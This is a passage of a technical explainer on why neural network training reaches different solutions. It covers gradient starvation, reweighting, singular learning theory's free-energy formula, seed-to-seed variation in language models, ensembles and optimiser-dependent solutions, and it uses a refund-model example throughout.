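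Weight decay can turn "late" into "never". If it pulls each weight towards zero at a rate κ, the equation becomes

dw/dt = 2(s − κ − w)w

A pattern weaker than κ then shrinks to zero however long training continues, although learning it would lower the loss on the data.

Nonlinear networks learn in a similar order. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies of small transformers that first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer fixed sequences, and later more complex skills such as induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. They also cite a result that infinitely wide networks learn a target faster the more closely it matches the main directions of variation in the data.

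This tendency to reach simple solutions before complex ones is called simplicity bias. It often helps. In its review of earlier work, *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) explains that this bias may be why networks with more parameters than examples can still do well on new data. Bayesian statistics separately explains why simple solutions can prevail when data are limited. But if the intended rule has a simple approximation, the network tends to learn the approximation first. If the run ends soon afterwards, whether the network has learned the full rule depends partly on the seed.

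### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned a simple approximation, the gradient towards the full rule becomes smaller. Suppose 1 request in 100 comes from a flagged account, 99 out of 100 flagged accounts are less than a month old, and no ordinary account is that new. The flag is a phrase in the staff's notes, which the network has to learn to read, while the account's age is a single number. The network will probably first learn to refuse new accounts, a shortcut that gives the right answer on 9,999 requests out of 10,000.

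With the refund model's loss, each example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. Before the network learns the shortcut, it approves flagged requests with a probability of about 0.99, so 100 of them contribute about 99 units to the gradient for reading the notes. Afterwards, it might approve new accounts with a probability of only 0.01. The 99 new accounts then contribute about 1 unit in total and the one older account contributes about 1 more, so the gradient falls from about 99 units to about 2.

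Researchers call this gradient starvation. As the model becomes more confident about new accounts, their contribution to the gradient shrinks towards zero, and only the older flagged account still trains the network to read the notes. A requirement that applied to 1 request in 100 now in effect applies to 1 in 10,000, and learning it would lower the loss by only 0.001 nats.

Because of that one older account, the data still specify the full rule, so it is a learning failure if a network learns only the shortcut.

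An early feature can also speed up later learning. In the targets that Abbe and colleagues studied, learning z₁ made the product z₁z₂ easier to find, and such products explain something that the individual bits do not. In the refund example, however, age and the flag explain almost the same decisions, so learning one removes most of the reason to learn the other.

### When tasks compete

Large models train on many tasks at once, and an update that improves one task can make another worse. Let g_c be the gradient of a common task, g_r the gradient of a rare one, and π the rare task's share of the data. For a small update, the change in the rare task's loss is approximately

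−η · (π‖g_r‖² + (1 − π)·g_r·g_c)

The dot product g_r·g_c is negative when the two gradients conflict. If they are equally long and π is 0.01, the rare task's loss falls only when the cosine of the angle between them is above about −0.01. At a cosine of −0.1, where the angle is only slightly more than a right angle, the rare task's loss rises almost nine times as fast as it would fall if the gradients were perpendicular.

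If some setting of the parameters solves both tasks, the conflict may be temporary. The common task's gradient shrinks as the network learns it, and in this example the rare task starts to improve once g_c is about a tenth as long as g_r. But in large networks, gradients can stay large until the end of the run, so the rare task may never start to improve.

If no parameter setting solves both tasks, further training can't resolve the conflict. For example, a single shared parameter might need to be 1 for the common task and −1 for the rare one. If the rare task makes up 1% of the data and the loss is squared error, the average loss is lowest at 0.98, which is close to the value the common task needs and far from the value the rare task needs. This is approximation error, and the remedy is a larger or differently designed network.

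### Reweighting and curricula

Developers can make a rare requirement count for more by multiplying its loss. In the refund model with 1 flag in 10,000, counting each flagged request 100 times cuts the wait from 1.1 million updates to about 6,200. The intended rule remains the optimum under any weights because it is right on every request. Kunstner and colleagues also found that giving more weight to rare classes could improve SGD, although they note that this changes the objective.

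That change can do harm when labels contain errors. Suppose staff record the wrong decision on a random 5 per cent of requests, and the developer gives every recorded refusal 100 times the weight of an approval. For ordinary accounts, this lowers the best approval probability from 0.95 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 100) = 0.16. A perfectly trained model would then refuse ordinary customers, which is a specification failure rather than a slow-learning problem. Weighting by the flag instead of the recorded decision would avoid this, because all requests from ordinary accounts would count equally.

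Reweighting also doesn't add information. If the data contain only a few flagged requests, a large network may memorise them instead of learning the rule. The developer also has to know which examples to reweight. In the gradient starvation example, giving all flagged requests more weight would mostly reinforce the shortcut, since 99 per cent of them come from new accounts. The developer would need to pick out the flagged requests from older accounts, which is easy only if they already suspect that the model is relying on account age.

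A curriculum changes the order or mix of examples during training, which can make a hard target easier to find. For a parity, for instance, starting with less evenly balanced inputs makes individual bits informative. But what the network learns early may not last. Suppose the refund model first trains for 1,000 updates on a mix in which half the requests are flagged, using exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1. It then refuses flagged requests with a probability of 0.96. When the developer switches to the natural mix, with 1 flag in 10,000, the model becomes more likely to approve requests in general, while the flag parameter barely moves. After about 3,200 more updates, the model is again more likely to approve a flagged request than to refuse it, and its probability of approving one later peaks at about 0.9.

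The model permanently relearns the rule only after about 510,000 updates on the natural mix. The curriculum roughly halves the total wait, but a developer who tested the model at the end of the first stage would have concluded that it had learned the rule. Keeping extra flagged requests in the mix throughout would prevent the model from forgetting the rule.

### When uneven data help

Differences between data sources can sometimes push SGD towards the rule that a developer wants. Xu and colleagues consider data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Part of the relationship between inputs and outputs is the same in every environment, and another, spurious part varies. The spurious part doesn't average out to zero, so the model with the lowest loss on the combined data includes it.

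In a comparison of two ways of forming minibatches, when each minibatch mixes all the environments, SGD learns both the part that stays the same across environments and the part that varies. It learns only the part that stays the same when each minibatch comes from a single environment and the learning rate is large.

A one-parameter version shows how this works. Let u² be the strength that the model gives to a pattern and c the pattern's true strength in the current environment. Each update is

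u ← (1 + η(c − u²))·u

While u is small, each update multiplies it by about 1 + ηc. At a learning rate of 0.8, a pattern with c = 1 in every environment at first grows by a factor of 1.8 per update, and u² eventually settles at 1. A spurious pattern might have c = 2 in half the environments and c = −1 in the other half, averaging 0.5. In mixed minibatches, it grows by a factor of 1.4 per update. In single-environment minibatches, the factor is 2.6 for one half of the environments and 0.2 for the other. One update of each kind multiplies u by 0.52, so the pattern shrinks toward zero. At a learning rate of 0.1, the single-environment factors are 1.2 and 0.9, and the pattern grows because their product is 1.08.

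The full proof concerns matrices and requires that the variation between environments be large compared with the average spurious strength, that the stable and spurious parts barely overlap, and that each minibatch contain enough examples. Under these conditions, SGD reaches the solution that Xu and colleagues want instead of the minimum of the combined loss. This result depends on how much each pattern's strength varies between environments, so SGD would also discard a genuine requirement whose strength varied enough.

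## Why a simpler, less accurate solution can win when data are limited

Simplicity bias also has a Bayesian explanation that doesn't depend on gradients. Even a learner that could weigh every possible parameter setting might favour a simple rule with a higher loss until it had seen enough data. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a formula for how much data is enough.

### From one parameter setting to a distribution

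SGD returns a single parameter setting. Bayesian inference instead assigns a probability to every setting θ. It starts from a prior φ(θ), which describes how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that the model with those parameters gives to all the correct answers. If ℓₙ(θ) is the average loss over n examples, measured in nats, that second probability is exp(−nℓₙ(θ)). The result is the posterior:

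posterior ∝ exp(−nℓₙ(θ)) · φ(θ)

Small differences in loss become decisive as examples accumulate. If two settings have the same prior and their losses differ by 0.001 nats per example, the one with lower loss is 2.7 times as probable after 1,000 examples and about 22,000 times as probable after 10,000.

But a network has infinitely many settings, so the useful quantity is the total probability of a region U, which is proportional to

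Z(U) = ∫ exp(−nℓₙ(θ)) · φ(θ) dθ, taken over U

A region with a slightly higher loss can have the larger total, Z, if it contains many more settings that work almost equally well. Physicists call −ln Z the free energy, F. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

### Why neural networks are singular

After n examples, the posterior gives similar weight to settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. A region's total weight therefore depends on the volume of settings within about 1/n of its lowest loss. The shape of the loss determines how fast that volume shrinks as n grows.

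With one parameter and a loss of θ², 100 times as many examples make the range of good settings 10 times narrower. With a loss of θ⁴, which is much flatter near zero, the range becomes only 3.2 times narrower. The volume of good settings, which here is the width of the range, shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ), where n is the number of examples and λ is 1/2 for θ² and 1/4 for θ⁴. λ is called the local learning coefficient (LLC). A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC.

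The models of classical statistics are regular, meaning that every small change to their parameters changes their predictions. Each parameter then adds 1/2 to λ, and with enough data the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the best fit. Neural networks are not regular, because many parameter settings can produce the same predictions. The mathematician Daniel Murfet calls this degeneracy in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). In the model y = u·w·x, for example, only the product of the two parameters affects the predictions, so λ is 1/2 at a solution with u·w = 1. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.

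The formal test for whether a model is singular uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes affect the predicted probabilities. If changing the parameters in some direction has no effect on these probabilities, the matrix has no inverse and the model is singular.

Solutions in the same network can differ in degeneracy. If a solution sets a hidden unit's output weight to zero, the unit's input weights can take any value and add nothing to the LLC (λ). A solution that uses the unit has to set those weights correctly. The LLC therefore works like a count of the parameters a solution needs. It depends on the network's design and on the data, so a rule that is short in English need not have a low LLC. The LLC also differs from sharpness. Both θ² and 100θ² have λ = 1/2, and the steeper curve only adds a constant to the free energy.

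### The free-energy formula

Around a local minimum with loss ℓ, the region's total is roughly e^(−nℓ) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

F ≈ nℓ + λ ln n

Watanabe proved this formula under certain technical conditions, with an error that grows only like ln ln n. The inaccuracy term, nℓ, grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the complexity term, λ ln n, grows much more slowly.

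Now compare a simple solution whose loss is higher by Δℓ with an accurate one whose LLC is higher by Δλ. Subtracting their free energies gives

F(simple) − F(accurate) ≈ nΔℓ − Δλ ln n

The simple solution is more probable as long as this difference is negative, which means

n/ln n < Δλ/Δℓ

Since n/ln n grows with n, the accurate solution eventually wins. But if Δℓ is exactly zero, as in underspecification, the simple solution wins however much data the developer collects.

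### The refund rule

Suppose a large network can handle the shop's refunds by either following the fraud flag or approving everybody. Suppose also that following the flag has an LLC higher by 10, which is what 20 parameters would add in a regular model. If 1 request in 100 is flagged, ignoring the flag raises the average loss by 0.056 nats. The ratio of the LLC difference to the loss difference, Δλ/Δℓ, is then 179. Approving everybody wins until n/ln n reaches that value, at about 1,300 requests.

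| Flagged requests | Δℓ (nats) | Δλ/Δℓ | Requests at the switch | Flagged requests among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.056 | 179 | 1,300 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0079 | 1,265 | 11,900 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0010 | 9,794 | 114,000 | 11 |

In every row, the posterior stops favoring the flag-blind solution after about a dozen flagged requests. This number barely changes when flags are rarer because each one adds more to the flag-blind solution's loss, which offsets the larger ln n. But the shop has to collect far more requests to get that dozen.

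The switch is abrupt. In the first row, the formula favours the flag-blind solution by about 480,000 to 1 at 1,000 requests and the intended rule by about 7 million to 1 at 1,600. In a real sample, the switch would come earlier or later depending on how many flags the sample happened to contain.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by disturbing the trained parameters and measuring how much the loss rises:

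estimated λ = nβ · (average loss after disturbance − loss at the trained parameters)

The disturbed settings are random draws from a posterior that keeps them close to the trained ones. The factor β, an inverse temperature, controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. For a loss of aθ², the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average, whatever the value of a, so the formula correctly gives 1/2.

### In-context linear regression

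Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025). Each training sequence has a hidden task t, a list of eight numbers. The sequence consists of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random list of eight numbers and y is t·x plus noise. The transformer has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The team drew the tasks from a fixed set of M tasks and trained separate networks with M between 1 and 32,768, and one with unlimited tasks.

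A network can solve this problem by memorising the M tasks and checking which of them fit the pairs so far. It can also use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that assumes only that t comes from a normal distribution. Suppose that tasks are single numbers, that training uses only t = 1 and t = −1, and that a sequence begins with x = 1 and y = 0.5. At the noise level in the experiment, memorising would give an estimate of 0.999 for t, and ridge regression would give 0.44. Memorising does much better than ridge regression on the training tasks, but much worse if the sequence comes from a new task with t = 0.5.

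For any finite number of training tasks M, memorising the tasks gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. As M grows, memorising has less of an advantage over ridge regression and requires the network to store more tasks. The free-energy formula therefore suggests that networks should go straight to memorising when M is small, pass through ridge regression first when M is moderate, and stay at ridge regression for a very long time when M is large.

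The networks roughly followed this pattern. With M up to 128 they ended close to the memorising method, and with M of 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression. For M between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks fell towards the level of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks increased with M and overtook that of the ridge networks at around the value of M where this fall and rise appeared. But it stopped increasing above M = 32, which surprised the team and may mean that those networks had only partly memorised the tasks.

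In this experiment, only the simpler solution generalises to new tasks. A developer who wanted a general regression tool would have done better to stop the moderate-M runs early. For that developer, the later change in solution is a specification failure, because the data favour memorising.

According to the Bayesian formula, memorising should eventually win for every finite M, but the networks with M of 362 or more never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including too little capacity, too little training and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference, but they could not tell which was responsible.

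The formula's two main terms also do not explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later switches to a general method. During the switch, training loss stays about the same while complexity falls. Carroll and colleagues think the smaller terms the formula leaves out might explain it.

### A gridworld with cheese

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* tests the idea on an agent that learns from rewards. The agent is a mouse in an open 11-by-11 grid that earns a reward when it reaches the cheese. The reward shrinks by a factor γ for every extra step. The cheese is in a random cell in a fraction α of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. A 15-layer network chooses the moves, and training makes moves that lead to reward more likely.

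The team measured failure by regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward of the current policy (the model's rule for choosing moves). The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the team could calculate regret exactly.

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, a typical run went through three phases:

| Phase | Behaviour | Average estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
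| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left region, taking in the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 |

Regret stayed roughly level within each phase. Between phases, it dropped quickly while the LLC estimate jumped. The averages come from 25 networks with different seeds. The team chose these settings because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, the networks skipped the second phase.

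The cheese is in a random cell in most episodes, so the rewards clearly favour going to the cheese. Underspecification therefore does not explain the first two phases. If training had stopped in the second phase, the result would have been a learning failure.

Higher values of γ also delayed the second phase. A detour of ten steps reduces the reward by 18 per cent at γ = 0.98 but by only 10 per cent at 0.99. The formula predicts a delay because a smaller gap in regret moves the switch to a larger n. But a smaller difference in reward also produces a weaker gradient, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

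The LLC rose at other points in training, but it gradually fell during the third phase as the network came to represent nearly the same policy in simpler ways.

The paper also proves a version of the free-energy formula for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss and the number of episodes in place of the number of examples. The theorem assumes that no episode can earn more than the best average reward from its starting position. This is true in the gridworld, where moves have fixed results. It would be false in a game that the best player wins half the time, because a win earns more than the average of wins and losses.

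The formula also requires a limit on how much the estimated regret varies from episode to episode near a solution. The first assumption guarantees this at the best policies, but it has to be checked separately at policies that are only locally best. The check matters because the account of the phases compares locally best policies with better ones. A version of the formula that uses the true regret, instead of an estimate from sampled episodes, does not need this condition.

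### From the posterior to SGD

All these networks learned through gradient updates, while the formula describes a Bayesian posterior. To connect the two, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that SGD at step t favours the same solutions as the posterior at some sample size n, which grows with t.

The refund calculations show that the number of training steps can't simply replace the number of examples. With exact gradients over the whole distribution, the data are effectively infinite, so a posterior's predictions would follow the flag from the beginning. Yet when 1 request in 10,000 was flagged, plain gradient descent needed about 10,000 times as many updates as sign descent on the same data. Repeated passes over the same data also add steps without increasing n, the number of examples.

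The staged learning in the two experiments is not strong evidence for the hypothesis either, because gradient descent alone produces such stages in deep linear networks. The hypothesis also makes the more specific prediction that the LLC rises at each transition, and it did. But other theories would also predict that a network becomes more complex as it learns a more demanding rule.

Murfet accepts that sudden changes during training and sudden changes in the posterior are different things, and that the link between them is not obvious. He proposes that stationary points of the loss shape both. In 2023 he and others hypothesised that every sudden transition in training has a corresponding transition in the posterior. Even if this is right, a transition in the posterior need not have a counterpart in training, because SGD might never reach a solution that the posterior strongly favours.

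In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are hard to reach. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, plain SGD settles into something close to a tempered posterior, adjusted for which weights the run can reach. "Tempered" means that each example counts for more or less than it would under ordinary Bayesian inference. The result applies only if SGD reaches a local steady state, and it covers plain SGD, not AdamW or Muon.

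Gradient noise might also make the theory apply earlier in training. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) points out that noise can keep SGD from lowering the loss any further on average, even in a region where the loss still has a slope. Such a region is effectively flat, so arguments about volume could apply from that point on, well before the parameters get near an optimum.

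### Is the formula accurate for real networks?

The formula is asymptotic, so the terms it leaves out can matter at finite n. If they favoured the flag-blind solution by 20 nats, the switch in the 1-in-100 case would come at about 1,700 requests instead of 1,300. A different prior can also delay a switch or prevent it.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critical essay, accepts the mathematics but argues that realistic networks are far from the large-data limit. In a network with very many parameters, the neglected terms could be enormous, and in the worst case the data needed to make them negligible grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

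Another objection in the essay is that the theory needs exact degeneracy, which the smallest imperfection destroys. For example, the loss θ⁴ + 0.0001θ² has λ = 1/2 in the limit of infinite data, because the θ² term dominates very close to zero. But up to roughly 100 million examples, the posterior behaves as if λ were 1/4, so the true λ is the wrong number to use for any smaller data set.

One of the essay's two examples of the objection is modular addition, a standard task in studies of grokking. A different theory correctly predicts the free energy for this task by treating each neuron's weights as random draws from a common distribution, with no special role for the basin around a singular point.

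The other case is approximating a network's weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. Singular learning theory gives a clear answer if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above it. In real networks, the singular values tend to fall off gradually, with no gap between the large and small ones. At a typical rate, the hundredth is about 16 per cent of the largest and the ten-thousandth about 2.5 per cent. According to the essay, treating the small values as zero gives the wrong free energy and even the wrong rate at which it grows with n.

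The dispute extends to the LLC estimates. According to the essay, they do not scale even roughly as the theory predicts, but they are still useful measurements, comparable to the heat capacity of a physical system. It cites work on modular addition in which the estimate tracked the description length of the network's algorithm. If that is right, the estimates in the regression and gridworld experiments can still rank solutions by complexity, but using them in n/ln n to predict a switch would be unreliable.

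Proponents reply that physicists routinely use such expansions far from the limit, and that some of Watanabe's own examples show the predicted effects with modest amounts of data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* treats the size of the neglected terms as an empirical question. Critics answer that theory can also estimate those terms, and some expect them to dominate in very large networks.

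Even if the formula were accurate, a shortcut could win in pretraining only if it raised the loss very little. If each of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the smaller *Olmo 3* model's main training stage counts as a separate example, a shortcut that lowered the LLC by a million would win only if it raised the loss by less than about 0.000005 nats per token, roughly the increase from ignoring a flag on 1 example in 3 million. With 10,000 examples, as in a small fine-tuning run, a shortcut that lowered the LLC by only 1,000 could win even if it raised the loss by up to 0.9 nats per example. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained parameters, though, and the formula's leading terms don't depend on the starting point.

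## Chance, order and optimiser: why equal training gives unequal models

The result of a real training run often depends on where it starts. Two developers can train the same network on the same distribution with the same loss and get models that behave differently. The difference may come from the initial parameters, the order of the data, rounding in the hardware, the optimiser or an earlier stage of training.

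### How much the loss varies

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured the effect of the seed on a language model with 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens of training text. They trained five models for each row of this table:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the final loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Initial parameters only | 0.0076 |
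| Data order only | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

Varying both made hardly more difference than varying one. If the two effects were independent, their variances would add and the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the result fits earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues, in which a very small disturbance produced most of the variation. Training amplifies small differences, so it matters little where they come from.

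This can happen fast. In the earlier sine example, each update at a learning rate of 0.04 tripled distances near the minimum. Two runs that start 0.0000001 apart there, roughly the rounding error of a 32-bit number near 1, are 0.018 apart after 11 updates.

Rounding can therefore separate two runs that have the same seed. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports repeating several language-model runs with the same data, settings and seed, and the final losses were within 0.0029 of the originals. A difference of 0.0029 is small, but it is almost three times the reduction in loss that the refund model gets from learning a flag that appears on 1 request in 10,000.

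Variation of this size makes it hard to compare training methods. The usual formula for the number of runs needed per method is

n ≈ 2·(3.24·σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference that the developer wants to detect. The factor 3.24 gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level. With σ = 0.0082 and Δ = 0.001, the developer would need about 1,400 runs of each method.

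### Fifty runs of one family

Pythia is a family of open language models trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the family, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original models, this makes ten runs per size. Each new seed changed both the initial parameters and the way documents were packed into minibatches.

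Most runs developed in much the same way. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and models of every size began to give better-than-random answers at around update 1,000. But similar accuracy did not mean the same answers. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two of the tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 around update 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until training ended at update 143,000. If a test has four options and models choose each equally often, two models agree by chance on 25 per cent of questions, and a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5 per cent. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that κ peaked early because all the models first settled on the same wrong answers.

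Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with spikes in loss and sudden drops in accuracy during training. No run of a smaller model was an outlier by the same standard. Statistics of the outliers' weights, such as the average size and spread, stopped following the usual pattern long before the test scores got worse. These statistics were still of little use for catching bad runs early, because the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates to predict a run's final performance reliably.

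### When seeds agree and when they diverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds to compare the probabilities that models give to every possible next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models p and q, averaged over contexts and pairs of seeds:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) · ln(p(token)/q(token))

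It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. The divergence changed in four phases:

| Updates | What the models predict | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Every token about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Overall token frequencies, with little use of context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that fit the context, to a growing extent | Falls sharply |
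| After 2,000 | Tokens that fit the context | Slowly rises in larger models |

In the third phase, the models move apart even though the loss falls throughout and every model is getting closer to the data. Suppose the right probability for a word is 0.8 and two models both start at 0.02. If one then reaches 0.5 and the other 0.2, both have improved, but their predictions now differ.

In the last phase, seeds of larger models converged again faster. Seeds of the smallest models never did, and they disagreed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they agreed less at the end of training than before it began.

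An average over all tokens hides large differences between models on rare tokens. Suppose one refund model approves ordinary requests with probability 0.9999 and requests flagged for fraud with probability 0.01, while another approves everything with probability 0.9999. Their divergence is about 9 nats on a flagged request, but if 1 request in 10,000 is flagged, the average is only 0.0009 nats. Each run sees few examples of flagged requests or rare tokens, so chance has more influence on what it learns about them, although rare tokens are not exceptions to a rule as flagged requests are.

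### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues traced differences in behaviour to the random seed alone. Later experiments show that the outcomes sometimes form two separate groups.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not, with few in between. No run succeeded below a minimum model size. Above it, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size.

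This gradual change can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one 0, and a larger model raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent. The average score goes from 36 to 54 per cent, but the most common score goes from 0 to 90. Most developers train one model at each size, so they are most likely to see the jump and conclude that only the larger model can learn the ability.

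The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy, which counts a sum as wrong if any digit is wrong, with a continuous measure based on the loss. This suggests that all-or-nothing scoring did not create the groups.

They also tested Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They reset the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did 80 runs for each mix. With 5 per cent exam questions, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero because they did not produce valid answers. With 10 per cent, some runs stayed near zero while others reached at least 25 per cent, the score for random guessing. Above 20 per cent, every run learned the answer format. A model three times as large learned it in every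 run with 10 per cent exam questions.

The two experiments show different kinds of failure. In the addition test, the training data contained no 40-digit sums, so it did not fully specify what the model should do with them. In the exam test, the data did specify the format, and some runs missed it even though 1 example in 10 came from the exam, which is closer to a learning failure. Restarting only the last layers of a trained model takes less compute than independent runs but only approximates them, so training from scratch might give a different mix of outcomes.

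In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report a similar split on a smaller scale. At a Greek company, they fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Two runs scored 76.2 and 76.4 per cent on a reasoning test, and the third scored 68.7. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that they had measured. Much of the difference was in habits such as leaving out the requested answer line, which the weak run did on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the other two. All three reasoned almost entirely in Greek.

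Three runs are too few to estimate how often such a failure occurs. If it happened in a third of all runs, a developer who tried three seeds would miss it about 30 per cent of the time.

### What ensembles gain

An ensemble combines several independently trained models. Kim and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities that K models gave to each token and rescaled the results so that they summed to 1. For the correct token y, this gives

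ensemble loss = average loss of the members + ln Z

where Z is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the geometric mean of the members' probabilities. If the members agree exactly, Z is 1 and the ensemble gains nothing. Any disagreement makes Z smaller than 1 and lowers the loss. For example, if one model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, Z is 0.8 and the ensemble's loss is 0.22 nats below the members' average.

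The gain therefore measures how much the models differ. With the settings that worked best for large ensembles, a single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.71, while an ensemble of eight had a loss of 3.32. The difference is nearly 50 times the standard deviation between seeds, 0.0082, although that standard deviation was measured with slightly different settings. Changing the seed can evidently change many individual predictions even when it hardly changes the loss. Some of the disagreement may come from the models memorising different details, since each was trained on many passes through the same small body of text.

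The best single model of this size, with its own settings, reached a loss of 3.57. Kim and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely large single model would only reach 3.43 on this amount of data. They also trained one 300-million-parameter model on the original data mixed with text generated by the ensemble, and it reached 3.36. This kept most of the ensemble's gain without the need to run eight models.

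To explain such gains, they cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. If several features each predict the right answer, a single network tends to learn only one of them, and which one depends on chance. In the shop, one model might refuse new accounts and another might read the flag, so together they would cover more cases. Training the models independently matters for this. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly as one system, the loss was only about 0.02 lower than for a single model.

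An ensemble doesn't preserve an ability that only a minority of its members have. Suppose one of eight refund models refuses a flagged request with probability 0.9999 and the other seven approve it with the same probability. If the ensemble averages their logits, it approves the request with probability 0.999. A developer could at least use the disagreement to find requests to look at, provided the test data include some flagged ones.

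### Solutions that depend on the optimiser

When many solutions fit the data, the optimiser helps determine which one training reaches. For example, a model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and be trained on a single example with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input and stops at weights of (1, 2). Sign descent, which Adam resembles, changes both weights by the same amount and stops at about (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions fit the example exactly, but for inputs (1, 0) the gradient descent model predicts 1 and the sign descent model predicts about 1.67.

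The optimiser also affects how much the starting point matters. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the overall size of the random initial weights. With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and minibatches of 128, every setting passed 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0 per cent with the smallest initial weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. With Adam, AdamW or Muon, accuracy on new images varied by 4 to 5 percentage points.

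The two-weight model y = u·w·x suggests how the influence of the starting point fades during training. The value of u² − w² is set at the start, and only gradient noise shrinks it, at a rate proportional to the learning rate squared. Das and colleagues therefore measure how far this influence has faded under plain SGD by summing η²/B over all updates, where η is the learning rate and B is the minibatch size.

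Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs increases this sum about 17-fold, but in the experiment it left the range almost unchanged. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 increases the sum 10,000-fold, and it cut the range from about 26 points to 8. Weight decay reduces the influence of the initial weights more directly, by shrinking whatever remains of them. With strong weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, the range was 0.3 points. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe eliminated it. This kind of dependence on the initial weights is therefore a sign of poorly chosen settings, at least for small image networks.

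*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, a position paper by Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), argues more broadly that the learning algorithm determines which of the functions allowed by a network's design can be reached by training. The paper argues that researchers mostly judge optimisers by speed, as if they all led to the same solution, and that they should also choose or design optimisers for the kind of solution they produce.

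One of its experiments compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changing one weight alters the gradient of another. With each optimiser, small networks started from the same parameters and learned three versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. The networks trained with Shampoo remembered the earlier versions best, and their internal features occupied fewer dimensions.

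The paper's other example is an update rule that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's own size. With a power of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a steady gradient of −1, a weight of 0.001 grows by 10 per cent per update and takes 73 updates to reach 1, compared with 10 under plain gradient descent. A weight that starts at 0.5 takes only 8 updates under the new rule, so training mostly relies on weights that are already large. Training is slower overall, but the other weights stay close to zero, and a developer can delete them with little loss of accuracy.

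Pascanu and colleagues compare their examples to thought experiments, and their evidence is thin because the networks are tiny and the task in the memory test changes during training. They also concede that rewriting a model's parameters can often have the same effect as changing its optimiser. But results from larger models support the general claim. In the biography experiment, for example, the models' recall of rare people depended on the optimiser.

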